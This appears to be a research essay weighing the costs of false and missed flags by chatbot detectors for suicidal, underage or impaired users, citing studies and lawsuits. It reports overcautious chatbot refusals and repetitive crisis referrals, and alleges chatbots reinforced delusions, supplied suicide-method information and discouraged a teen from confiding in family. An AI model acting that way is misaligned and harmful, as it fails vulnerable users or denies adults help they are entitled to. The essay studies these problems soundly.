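The structured system scores better than the direct prompt in every row, so an operator can choose between them without deciding how much worse a miss is than a wrongful restriction. But whether to use a detector at all depends on that judgment. If a miss is more than about 88 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, restricting everyone scores better than the structured system. If it is less than about twice as bad, the direct prompt does more harm than restricting nobody.

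A decision curve plots each detector's net benefit against the threshold, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. A detector is worth using where its curve is above both lines. To draw the curve properly, a researcher applies each threshold to the detector's scores and recounts the flags. The table above keeps each system's yes-or-no answers fixed and changes only the penalty for false flags, so it may understate what a system could achieve if its threshold were adjusted.

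A detector can have a higher net benefit than another even if a smaller share of its flags are correct. On Verily's messages, OpenAI's moderation filter had a specificity of 0.999 but a sensitivity of 0.419. Among a million messages with 500 genuine cases, it would make about 210 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so 17% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6% for the Verily filter. But if a miss is 200 times worse than a needless banner, the Verily filter has a net benefit of 455 cases per million messages and OpenAI's filter has 205, because the additional cases that OpenAI's filter misses outweigh the false flags it avoids.

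OpenAI's filter is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless flag. That comparison depends on a single false flag, in a test that OpenAI's filter was only partly designed for. On NVIDIA's messages, OpenAI's filter had a specificity of 0.899. If that specificity held in a real service, both filters would do more harm than good, even if they only triggered a banner.

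### Where the cost rule can go wrong

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it needs calibrated scores. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set in which suicidal users wrote half the messages, and an operator uses it where they write 0.05%. If suicidal users are about ten times as likely as other users to write a particular message, the true probability that it came from a suicidal user is 0.5%. The detector would score that message at 91% because it was calibrated for a rate of 50%. An operator that set the threshold at 0.5% without correcting the scores would flag almost every message with any hint of distress, and a great many with none.

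Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of labelled data. If an operator reviewed 2,000 messages that each had a corrected score of 0.5%, it should expect about 10 genuine cases. Finding exactly 10 would still be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.92%. The reviewers would also have to label the messages very accurately, because wrongly marking just 10 harmless ones as suicidal would double the apparent rate.

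The two errors are hard to weigh against each other because they cause different kinds of harm to different people. A needless banner interrupts an adult for a few seconds, while missing a vulnerable user may contribute to a death. Setting the threshold at zero, on the grounds that no number of interruptions could outweigh a death, would show the banner to everyone. People would soon learn to ignore it, including those it was meant for.

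That example also breaks another assumption of the rule, that the harm from one flag doesn't depend on how many others there are. Two hundred needless banners may reach 200 people once each, or the same crime writer 200 times. The writer might tolerate the first few and then move to a service with no safeguards. An operator could total the harm to each user over a month, but it would then have to estimate how quickly annoyance builds up.

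A miss matters only to the extent that the response would have helped. Suppose an operator judges a miss to be 200 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming that a helpline banner always prevents the harm. If the banner prevents it in only one case out of ten, the ratio falls to 20 and the threshold for showing the banner rises from 0.5% to about 5%. If the banner never helps, the operator has no reason to show it at any probability. A response can also make things worse for a correctly flagged user, for instance by leading a suicidal person to stop talking about their thoughts. In that case, a more accurate detector would do more damage.

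The harm from a missed flag also depends on how the assistant responds without one. The mental health chatbot Ash gave crisis resources in nearly all the risky conversations that its separate classifier was found to have missed, so most of those misses did less harm than the classifier's record alone would suggest. Newer general-purpose models also respond better than older ones. Transluce, a research organisation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis, reported in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. The older models GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82%.

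If most of the harm from missing a delusional user comes from the assistant agreeing with the delusion, a threshold chosen for GPT-4o may now be too low. For example, if the harm from a miss fell to a fifth of its earlier level, a cost ratio of 200 would drop to 40, and the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 2.4%.

Some harms, such as the intrusion of profiling every user to find the minors, don't depend on the threshold. An operator deciding whether to run the detector would have to subtract this harm from the detector's net benefit. At a cost ratio of 10, the structured system's net benefit is 75 minors per 1,000 users higher than that of restricting everyone, which requires no profiling. Someone who considers profiling 1,000 people worse than failing to protect 75 minors should therefore prefer to restrict everyone.

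## What a false positive costs

The harm from a false positive depends mainly on what the service does after flagging someone. If a chatbot wrongly flags a crime novelist as suicidal, she might lose a few seconds to a helpline banner, or she might have to explain herself to police officers at her door.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged person can lose | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | A few seconds, and sometimes the sense of being understood | Dismiss it |
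| Simplified or shortened answer | Information, often without knowing it | Ask again, if they notice |
| Teen version | Some content and features | Prove their age |
| Demand for identification | Privacy | Rely on the company to delete the data |
| Closed account | Access and stored conversations | Appeal, if the company allows it |
| Notice to a relative | Control over who knows | None |
| Police visit or forced hospital stay | Liberty, and possibly work, housing or safety | None |

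### Unwanted crisis messages and refusals

*Beyond the Single Turn* describes a man who told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He said he felt "infantilized", because he already knew he could see a doctor.

The researchers interviewed only six users and ten mental health professionals, so the interviews show how a refusal can feel but not how often it feels that way. They also surveyed 53 people, who rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average ratings were 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, close to the midpoint of 4. Most of the examples came from online complaints, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. One user was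 angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it had been right.

Crisis messages can also annoy people who really are in crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes a respondent who was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep instead of calling. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt, scripted refusal can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person isolated, which might put them in more danger. The argument is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

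A larger survey found that people generally accept referrals but may not act on them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of them, and most of those people thought it should. But people who received this suggestion more often were not clearly more likely to have contacted a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggesting a friend or relative was associated with twice the odds that the person contacted someone they trusted. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned one.

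Repetition seems to matter more than the occasional referral. In the same survey, 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of them said a chatbot should not respond that way. The more often people received such replies, the more bad outcomes they reported, such as feeling worse after the conversation.

### Simplified or withheld answers

No study appears to have tested how unimpaired adults react when a chatbot classifies them as impaired and simplifies its replies. The closest evidence comes from research on elderspeak, a simplified and often babyish way of talking to older people. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and found that younger caregivers typically start using it when they notice signs of old age or impairment. A chatbot that simplified its replies after detecting a small vocabulary would be doing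 something similar.

In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* (2026), Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues showed 45 German patients over 70 two versions of the same nursing scene. In one, the nurse spoke neutrally. In the other, she used elderspeak, calling the patient "my dear", saying "we" when she meant "you", and speaking loudly and slowly. Forty patients preferred the neutral version, one preferred elderspeak, and four had no preference. Asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that they would feel disrespected, patients averaged 1.2 for neutral speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

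The study excluded people with dementia or low scores on a cognitive test, so its participants resemble people a detector wrongly flags as impaired. But they were judging a video, and a text chatbot can't raise its voice. Some also said they would accept "my dear" from a nurse they knew well.

In *The two faces of elderspeak*, García (2026) argues that shorter sentences can help older people understand, while exaggerated intonation does more to make them feel patronised, especially alongside other features of elderspeak. Text has no spoken intonation, so a chatbot that wrote short sentences without pet names or excessive praise might cause little offence.

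Condescension may also lead people who do need help to resist it. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 care encounters between nursing staff and 16 patients. The patients resisted care in almost half of the encounters. When the share of elderspeak (condescending speech to older adults) in the staff's speech was 15 percentage points lower, the odds of resistance were 62% lower. Staff may use more elderspeak with patients who are already resisting, which could explain some of this link.

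Leaving information out may do more harm than an irritating tone. Suppose a retired accountant uses dictation software that garbles her messages, and a chatbot flags her as cognitively impaired. When she asks it to compare two pensions, it gives her three short sentences that omit the charge for withdrawing money early. She might choose the wrong pension without knowing that other users get a fuller answer. Because she wouldn't know to complain, a company that measured these errors by counting complaints would underestimate them.

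### Adults in ChatGPT's teen version

Adults were already complaining about ChatGPT's age prediction in November 2025. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported that users on Reddit and X, some of them paying subscribers, had received messages saying they appeared to be under 18. One asked why paying by credit card did not prove they were an adult. Another said they told OpenAI that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI corrected their age without asking for identification.

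When OpenAI rolled the system out more widely in January 2026, TechRadar found similar complaints. One user wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others worried that the company might train its models on the images. OpenAI replied that adults could confirm their age in their settings and that it would keep improving the system.

These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, because adults whom the system classified correctly had no reason to post, and some of the complaints could have come from teenagers. OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect". With roughly 900 million adults using ChatGPT each week, a 1% error rate would affect about nine million people.

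How much an adult loses when misclassified as a teen depends on what they use ChatGPT for. Someone asking about tax might not notice the teen version, while a novelist working on a violent or romantic scene through roleplay would. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and passes on a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

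This answers some of the privacy complaints, but a misclassified adult still has to give another company personal information to correct an error they did not make. Biometric Update also criticises OpenAI for calling Persona a fast and simple identity check without plainly labelling it as biometric or facial recognition.

Some adults may not be able to use the check. According to OpenAI's help page, verification is not available for every account, and the mobile apps have been showing the option to people who can't use it. The page also lists verification as available at any time to adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version. So the people most likely to be stuck are those who have been in the teen version from the start, perhaps because they entered the wrong birth year. They can email OpenAI, but the page gives no timeframe for a correction.

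### Closed accounts and lost trust

Closing a user's account does more harm than limiting its content, because the user also loses their stored conversations and any work in them. An adult could lose their Claude.ai account this way if Anthropic reviewed it and wrongly concluded that they were a minor.

Losing access to a chatbot could be especially hard on someone who relies on it for support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. A disabled woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad" and would not suddenly have a full social calendar.

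People may also stop talking about their distress if it leads to restrictions or a report. One therapist in the same study said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, some clients say they won't tell her anything more because they don't want her to call the police again. A therapist can try to rebuild trust at the next session, but a chatbot user can switch to another chatbot, as one participant did by moving to Gemini after ChatGPT refused their requests.

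Fear of the consequences can also keep people from confiding in a professional. In the survey, 21% of participants gave this as a reason for turning to AI. One of them said that if they went into hospital, nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Such a user might be just as reluctant to confide in a chatbot that could call for outside help.

*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) offers less direct evidence. It found Reddit users who kept sensitive thoughts from ChatGPT, but to protect their privacy rather than to avoid restrictions. No study appears to have compared what the same users disclosed before and after a restriction. If restrictions do make users disclose less, false positives could lead to more false negatives, because explicit statements are the easiest signs of distress to detect.

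Warning people in advance might make them feel less betrayed. Another therapist in *Beyond the Single Turn* tells every patient that she has to act if she believes they might kill themselves. Chatbot users often don't know who can see their messages or what might happen as a result. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) leaves open whether AI should breach confidentiality when someone is in imminent danger, as clinicians do, and notes that current systems lack privacy protections equivalent to those for US medical records.

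### Calls to relatives and the police

If the novelist's brother receives a mistaken alert, he may keep worrying even after she explains that she was writing a scene, and she may have to discuss her mental health with someone she would not have chosen to tell. OpenAI's trusted contact feature reduces this risk for adults by letting them choose the contact and having a person review each case before any alert is sent.

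One false positive can make another more harmful. If ChatGPT wrongly placed the novelist in the teen version and then wrongly flagged her as suicidal, OpenAI could, in principle, contact her parents or the authorities, as Altman promised for suicidal under-18s.

Even when someone tells a chatbot they are suicidal, people disagree about whether it should bring in another person. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to such a statement. Of the participants, 22% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and human contact an average of 1.3 places above replies that continued the conversation. Among those with two or more signs of high risk, the gap was only 0.07 places. The question was hypothetical, and participants' preferences do not show which reply would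 keep them safest.

US crisis lines sometimes trace a caller's location or send police on a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. *Beyond the Single Turn* cites news reports of families who asked for mental health support and got a police response that ended badly, particularly in marginalised communities. These reports do not show how often welfare checks cause harm, and none concerns a visit prompted by a chatbot's flag.

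### Forced hospital stays

The evidence is stronger on what can happen after police take someone to hospital. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied 16,630 first assessments for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from June 2014 to the end of 2023. If emergency doctors judged someone a danger to themselves or others, they could hold that person for up to five days. They held 78% of the people they assessed.

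Doctors try to hold the people in the most danger, so simply comparing those who were held with those who were released would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on patients being assigned to doctors almost at random, usually according to which doctor was free. One doctor held only 11% of patients, while 46 of the 424 doctors held everyone.

Suppose that of 100 similar patients arriving on the same shift, a strict doctor would hold 90 and a lenient one 70. The 20 patients whom only the strict doctor would hold are judgement calls. If the strict doctor's patients have an average of 0.2 more deaths per 100, and the extra hospital stays are the only cause, each extra stay raises the risk of death on average by 0.2 / 20, or one percentage point.

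In these judgement-call cases, hospitalisation raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Employment and earnings fell, and more people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year began to use one. Some patients may have lost their jobs or homes because they spent a few days in hospital.

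The study can't estimate the effect of involuntary hospitalisation on people whom every doctor would have held, so it does not show that the practice is harmful in general. Its results are preliminary and come from one county, where doctors held an unusually high share of patients after a mentally ill man opened fire at a local psychiatric hospital in 2012. The method also assumes that the assessing doctor affected what happened later only by deciding whether to hold the patient.

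Judgement-call patients, about whom doctors might disagree, are not necessarily false positives, since nobody can know what they would have done if released. Still, someone a chatbot flagged by mistake would more likely be a judgement call than a case where every doctor saw danger.

An alert to a relative could start this process. Friends and family made nearly half of the referrals in the county, and officials approved 84% of calls from the public. They could reject a call if the caller had not witnessed the behaviour, so a relative acting only on a chatbot's alert might not get approval. Police officers did not need approval to bring someone in for assessment.

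### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Human review can stop a mistaken flag before it reaches a relative or the police, but false flags make the reviewers' job harder. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal messages, the Verily filter would flag about 8,500 of every million messages, about 495 of them correctly. If each flag took two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take more than 280 hours.

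Hospital staff who hear constant false alarms from monitors can start to respond slowly or ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The same could happen to reviewers who read about 16 harmless messages for every genuine case. If careful reviewers recognised 95% of the 495 genuine cases and tired ones recognised 80%, the tired reviewers would miss about 74 more. No published study appears to have measured alert fatigue among people who review chatbot flags.

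Tired reviewers might also approve too many alerts, because someone who has little time and fears being blamed for a death has a reason to approve doubtful ones. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that doctors sometimes overtreat patients because they fear legal liability, and suggest that this fear may have influenced decisions to hospitalise.

### Overriding a capable adult on a guess

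The autonomy argument is that capable adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including unwise ones. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to assume that someone has capacity unless there is proof that they lack it, and an unwise decision is not proof. A chatbot's flag is much weaker evidence than a capacity assessment. If only 6% of flags are correct and a service overrides the decisions of everyone it flags, 94 of every 100 people it overrides will not be vulnerable.

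On this view, overriding people wrongs them even if it does them no other harm. The man the chatbot told to see a doctor lost almost nothing in practical terms, but he objected to being treated as though he could not have thought of that himself.

Supporters of intervention reply that a small inconvenience to many people can be worth a large benefit to a few. If 16 people each take a few seconds to dismiss a helpline banner, they lose about a minute in total, and one person in danger may get help. The banner also doesn't stop anyone from continuing the conversation. Anyone might need a helpline one day, so even people who don't need the banner now have some reason to accept it.

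That reply works for a banner because it is a minor interruption and easy to dismiss, but only if the banner helps someone. It is less convincing for the teen version, since a misclassified adult is restricted to protect children and won't need that protection later. Many adults would still accept a restriction they could lift in a few minutes. They have less reason to accept it if they can't verify their age or need to keep their identity private.

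The reply fails when the response can endanger people. Suppose police take 100 flagged people to hospital, six of whom are in danger, and doctors hold 20 of the other 94. If each of those 20 stays raised the risk of death by one percentage point, as in the judgement-call cases, they would cause 0.2 deaths on average. To offset this, the intervention would have to reduce the risk of death for the six people in danger by more than three percentage points each. That would be a very large reduction, given that 5.5% of high-risk psychiatric patients died by suicide over about five years in the 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues that Teismann and colleagues describe.

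The Pennsylvania estimate may not apply to people flagged by a chatbot, and the calculation would change if the six were in much greater danger than those psychiatric patients. But a company that wanted to send police in response to such flags would need evidence that the people it flagged were in that much danger and that a forced hospital stay would reduce the danger.

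## What a false negative costs

When someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot and the company alerted nobody, an outsider can't easily tell what went wrong. The person may have written nothing that suggested danger. The detector may have missed what they wrote. Or the detector may have flagged them correctly, and the company did too little.

| What happened | Detection error? | What might have helped |
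|---|---|---|
| The text contained no signs | No | Asking the user, or information from outside the chat |
| The detector missed the signs | Yes | A better detector or a lower threshold |
| The detector flagged the signs, but the response was inadequate | No | A better response |

If researchers score a detector against users' true condition, vulnerable users who showed no sign of it in their messages still count as false negatives, even though no detector could have identified them from those messages. A user whom the system flagged but the company then failed to help is a true positive, so a lower threshold would not help them.

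People who sue over a missed threat often don't know whether the system failed to detect it or was never designed to. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit that a victim's widow filed over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She claims that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat. She would probably need OpenAI's internal records to find out which.

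### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

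If this account is right, the main failure was an inadequate response. The complaint also describes one missed sign, a photograph that Adam uploaded on the day he died. The moderation system allegedly scored it at 0% for self-harm, even though his earlier messages made its meaning clear.

A single flag is weak evidence, because a crime writer's messages could score just as high. The evidence is much stronger when a 16-year-old who calls the chatbot his "primary lifeline" is flagged hundreds of times in a few months, but only if the system adds up the flags. The Raines allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations this way, and that the analysis would have revealed his growing isolation and his farewells.

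OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argues that he broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

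OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and says the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

If ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, it had detected signs of danger, and the two accounts disagree about whether the referrals were enough and what else its replies contained. His parents allege that it also gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. A more sensitive detector that triggered more of the same referrals might not have changed the outcome.

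In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many more messages. The Raines also cite OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on a self-harm measure in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer tests may also have used harder prompts, so length might not explain the whole drop.

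No court appears to have decided which side is right. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that a California court had coordinated a number of ChatGPT mental health cases into a single proceeding. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco that December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Other minors, and users with delusions

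The family of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, claiming that he killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. By the time the Raines sued OpenAI, the judge in the Character.AI case had allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

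A suicide detector would not normally check for obsession with a character. If the boy's messages showed only attachment, such a detector could have worked as designed and still flagged nothing. If they also showed that he was in danger, either the company's systems failed to flag him or they flagged him and the response was inadequate.

The same uncertainty affects a newer case against OpenAI. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them. They say he had no history of mental illness. If that is right, the conversation may have been the only possible warning, which would make missing it especially serious.

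In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate's lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions for months, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. When he asked it for a clinical evaluation, it replied that his "Delusion Risk Score" was "Near zero", according to the estate's lawyers (Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*).

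If the allegation is true, ChatGPT missed signs that were in the text. A separate classifier might have flagged Soelberg anyway, but only if OpenAI was running one for psychosis. ChatGPT had been agreeing with him for months, and its reassuring score was probably further agreement rather than a measurement.

A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the estate's case could continue alongside a state lawsuit over the mother's death. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the state case has joined a dozen others against OpenAI.

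Michael Lines's lawsuit involves a more explicit cue. He claims he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he took medication for bipolar disorder. He alleges that while he was manic, ChatGPT agreed that he was Jesus Christ, and that nobody flagged his chats for human review. He later survived a suicide attempt. OpenAI had not commented when Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reported the case. A mention of bipolar medication makes mania a likelier explanation for what a user writes next, though it doesn't show that the user is manic.

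The clearest example of a correct flag followed by a disputed response concerns danger to other people. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for content about gun violence, and the company closed it without telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after she allegedly killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The victims' lawyers claim that OpenAI's investigators had recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI disputes their version of the decision, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

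Closing the account may also have made the next warning harder to detect. A new account has no history, so a system that relies on months of messages has to start again.

These lawsuits can't show how often detectors miss people. Each is one side's account of a case that ended badly, and people helped by a timely flag have no reason to sue. Most families would also never learn what a relative had told a chatbot.

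### Advice that is safe only for some people

Failing to recognise a vulnerable user can do harm even when the user is not in crisis. Suppose a healthy 27-year-old runner and a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia both ask how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories moderately is reasonable for the runner but dangerous for the teenager.

In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues use this example to introduce an experiment on what an evaluator misses without knowing the user. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety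 from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for each client.

The table gives the average rating across the three models.

| What the evaluator knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability user | 2.9 | 3.0 |

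The same answers scored about two points lower, dropping from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", when the evaluator knew the user was highly vulnerable. A company that tested its assistant only on generic users would miss this problem.

The evaluator was a language model, and the researchers did not check its ratings against experts' judgements. Telling a model that a client is ill, isolated and in debt may also prime it to detect danger, just as naming the risk of grooming made models detect more of it. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment measured estimated risk rather than actual harm.

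In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, as a user might. For highly vulnerable clients, the answers' ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4. An evaluator who knew nothing about the client would still have rated the answers about a point higher.

This is probably the closest evidence on how much a correct flag would improve ordinary advice. Giving the assistant relevant facts about the person improved its advice, but not enough. A bare flag would give it less information, because "this user is vulnerable" does not reveal whether the problem is debt, anorexia or memory loss. The profiles were not designed to represent dementia, so the experiment provides little evidence about the consequences of missing cognitive impairment.

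### Harm that builds over a conversation

A detector that recognises a vulnerable user only in the eighth message has missed seven chances to respond. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how a conversation can deteriorate before then. The team, based mainly at Oxford and University College London, had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan.

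Testing each of the 30 combinations of condition and aim three times with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest for simulated users with mania and psychosis. Often no single reply looked terrible, but each supportive answer reinforced the problem a little. The chatbots scored significantly lower when the simulated users were psychologically healthy adults with the same aims.

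Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1.0, GPT-5 averaged about 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, though Grok was an exception. The consequences of missing the same user therefore depend heavily on which chatbot they are talking to.

The researchers also tested whether one better reply would improve the rest of a conversation. They replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured. The difference was modest, roughly 0.4 points if the published coefficient uses the original ten-point scale. A detector that triggered one careful reply early might do some good, but probably not enough by itself.

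The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, and the University of Oxford warns that the results don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. The researchers tested the models without the banners, classifiers and memory that consumer products may add. When 27 clinicians rated some of the replies, their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.49), though this was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.41). The senior author works for Microsoft, and the study did not test Microsoft's Copilot.

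### Whether a correct flag would have helped

The harm caused by a miss is the harm that a flag would have prevented. Suppose that, among the vulnerable users of a hypothetical service, ten would die by suicide in a year without any intervention. If the detector catches 80% of them and the response saves one in ten of those it reaches, the system prevents 0.8 deaths a year:

deaths prevented = 10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8

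Raising sensitivity to 90% would increase this to 0.9. Doubling the effectiveness of the response with the same detector would increase it to 1.6. This assumes that people who are harder to detect would benefit from the response as much as the others, which may not be true. Still, when a response rarely works, improving it is likely to save more lives than improving the detector.

A helpline message works only if the user reads it, decides to call, gets through and finds the call useful. There is little evidence on how many chatbot users complete these steps. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found no clear link between these messages and contact with a professional, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

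The Raine case can't settle the question either. If OpenAI is right, more than 100 referrals failed to prevent one death, but someone who called a helpline after the first referral and recovered would not appear in a lawsuit. No published study appears to have followed users of a general-purpose assistant after a crisis message to see how many sought help. The audit of the chatbot Ash checked whether Ash gave resources, but not whether anyone used them.

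Other responses don't depend on the user doing anything. An assistant can stop agreeing with a delusion, and a service can move a child to a restricted version. A correct flag is more reliably useful in these cases, though its value still varies. OpenAI's age prediction reportedly missed 12% of minors at one point. Missing a child who only wanted help with fractions would have done little harm, but missing one who used the adult version for sexual roleplay could have done much more.

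### How the law shifts the balance

New York has required a suicide-detection protocol since November 2025, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's first law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a protocol and, as passed, lets people injured by a violation sue. A later California law, named after Adam Raine, adds a duty to notify a parent.

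These laws require companies to have a procedure, but they don't set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of false flags. From July 2027, California's first law also requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the detector flagged many people who were writing fiction, and the count leaves out users in danger whom the detector missed.

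Lawsuits add a stronger incentive. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

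It is still unclear how far companies are liable. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the law on defective products therefore does not apply (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

If courts made companies pay for misses but not for false flags, companies would have a reason to flag too many people. Suppose again that missing a minor does ten times as much harm as wrongly restricting an adult, which puts the threshold at 9%. If a company pays in full for each miss but bears only a twentieth of the harm to adults, through cancelled subscriptions, then a miss costs it 200 times as much as a false flag, and its threshold falls to 0.5%.

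The remedies people ask for can increase this pressure. Lines wants a court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically. Such an order would also cut off crime writers, worried parents and people in danger who still wanted to talk.

But a company that pays for very few of its misses may flag too few people. If it paid for only one miss in a hundred and still bore a twentieth of the harm to adults, a miss would cost it only twice as much as a false flag, and its threshold would rise to 33%. Greater liability for misses would then lower the threshold toward the right level, though too much would lower it past that level.

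Liability can also discourage a company from looking for vulnerable users. The Raines and the Tumbler Ridge victims use OpenAI's flags as evidence that it knew about the danger, and a company with no detector would have no such records. State laws that protect minors only once a company knows, or should know, their age create a similar problem. Requiring companies to run a detector makes it harder for them to avoid responsibility by not looking. But once a flag exists, ignoring it is legally risky even when it is probably wrong, so a cautious company may act on every flag.

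## Unequal error rates between groups

A detector's overall error rates can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a fifth of the people in danger on a service write in a dialect that the detector handles badly. A detector that finds 80% of all the people in danger might find 90% of the others but only 40% of the dialect speakers, so it would miss dialect speakers six times as often as the others.

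### Where the differences come from

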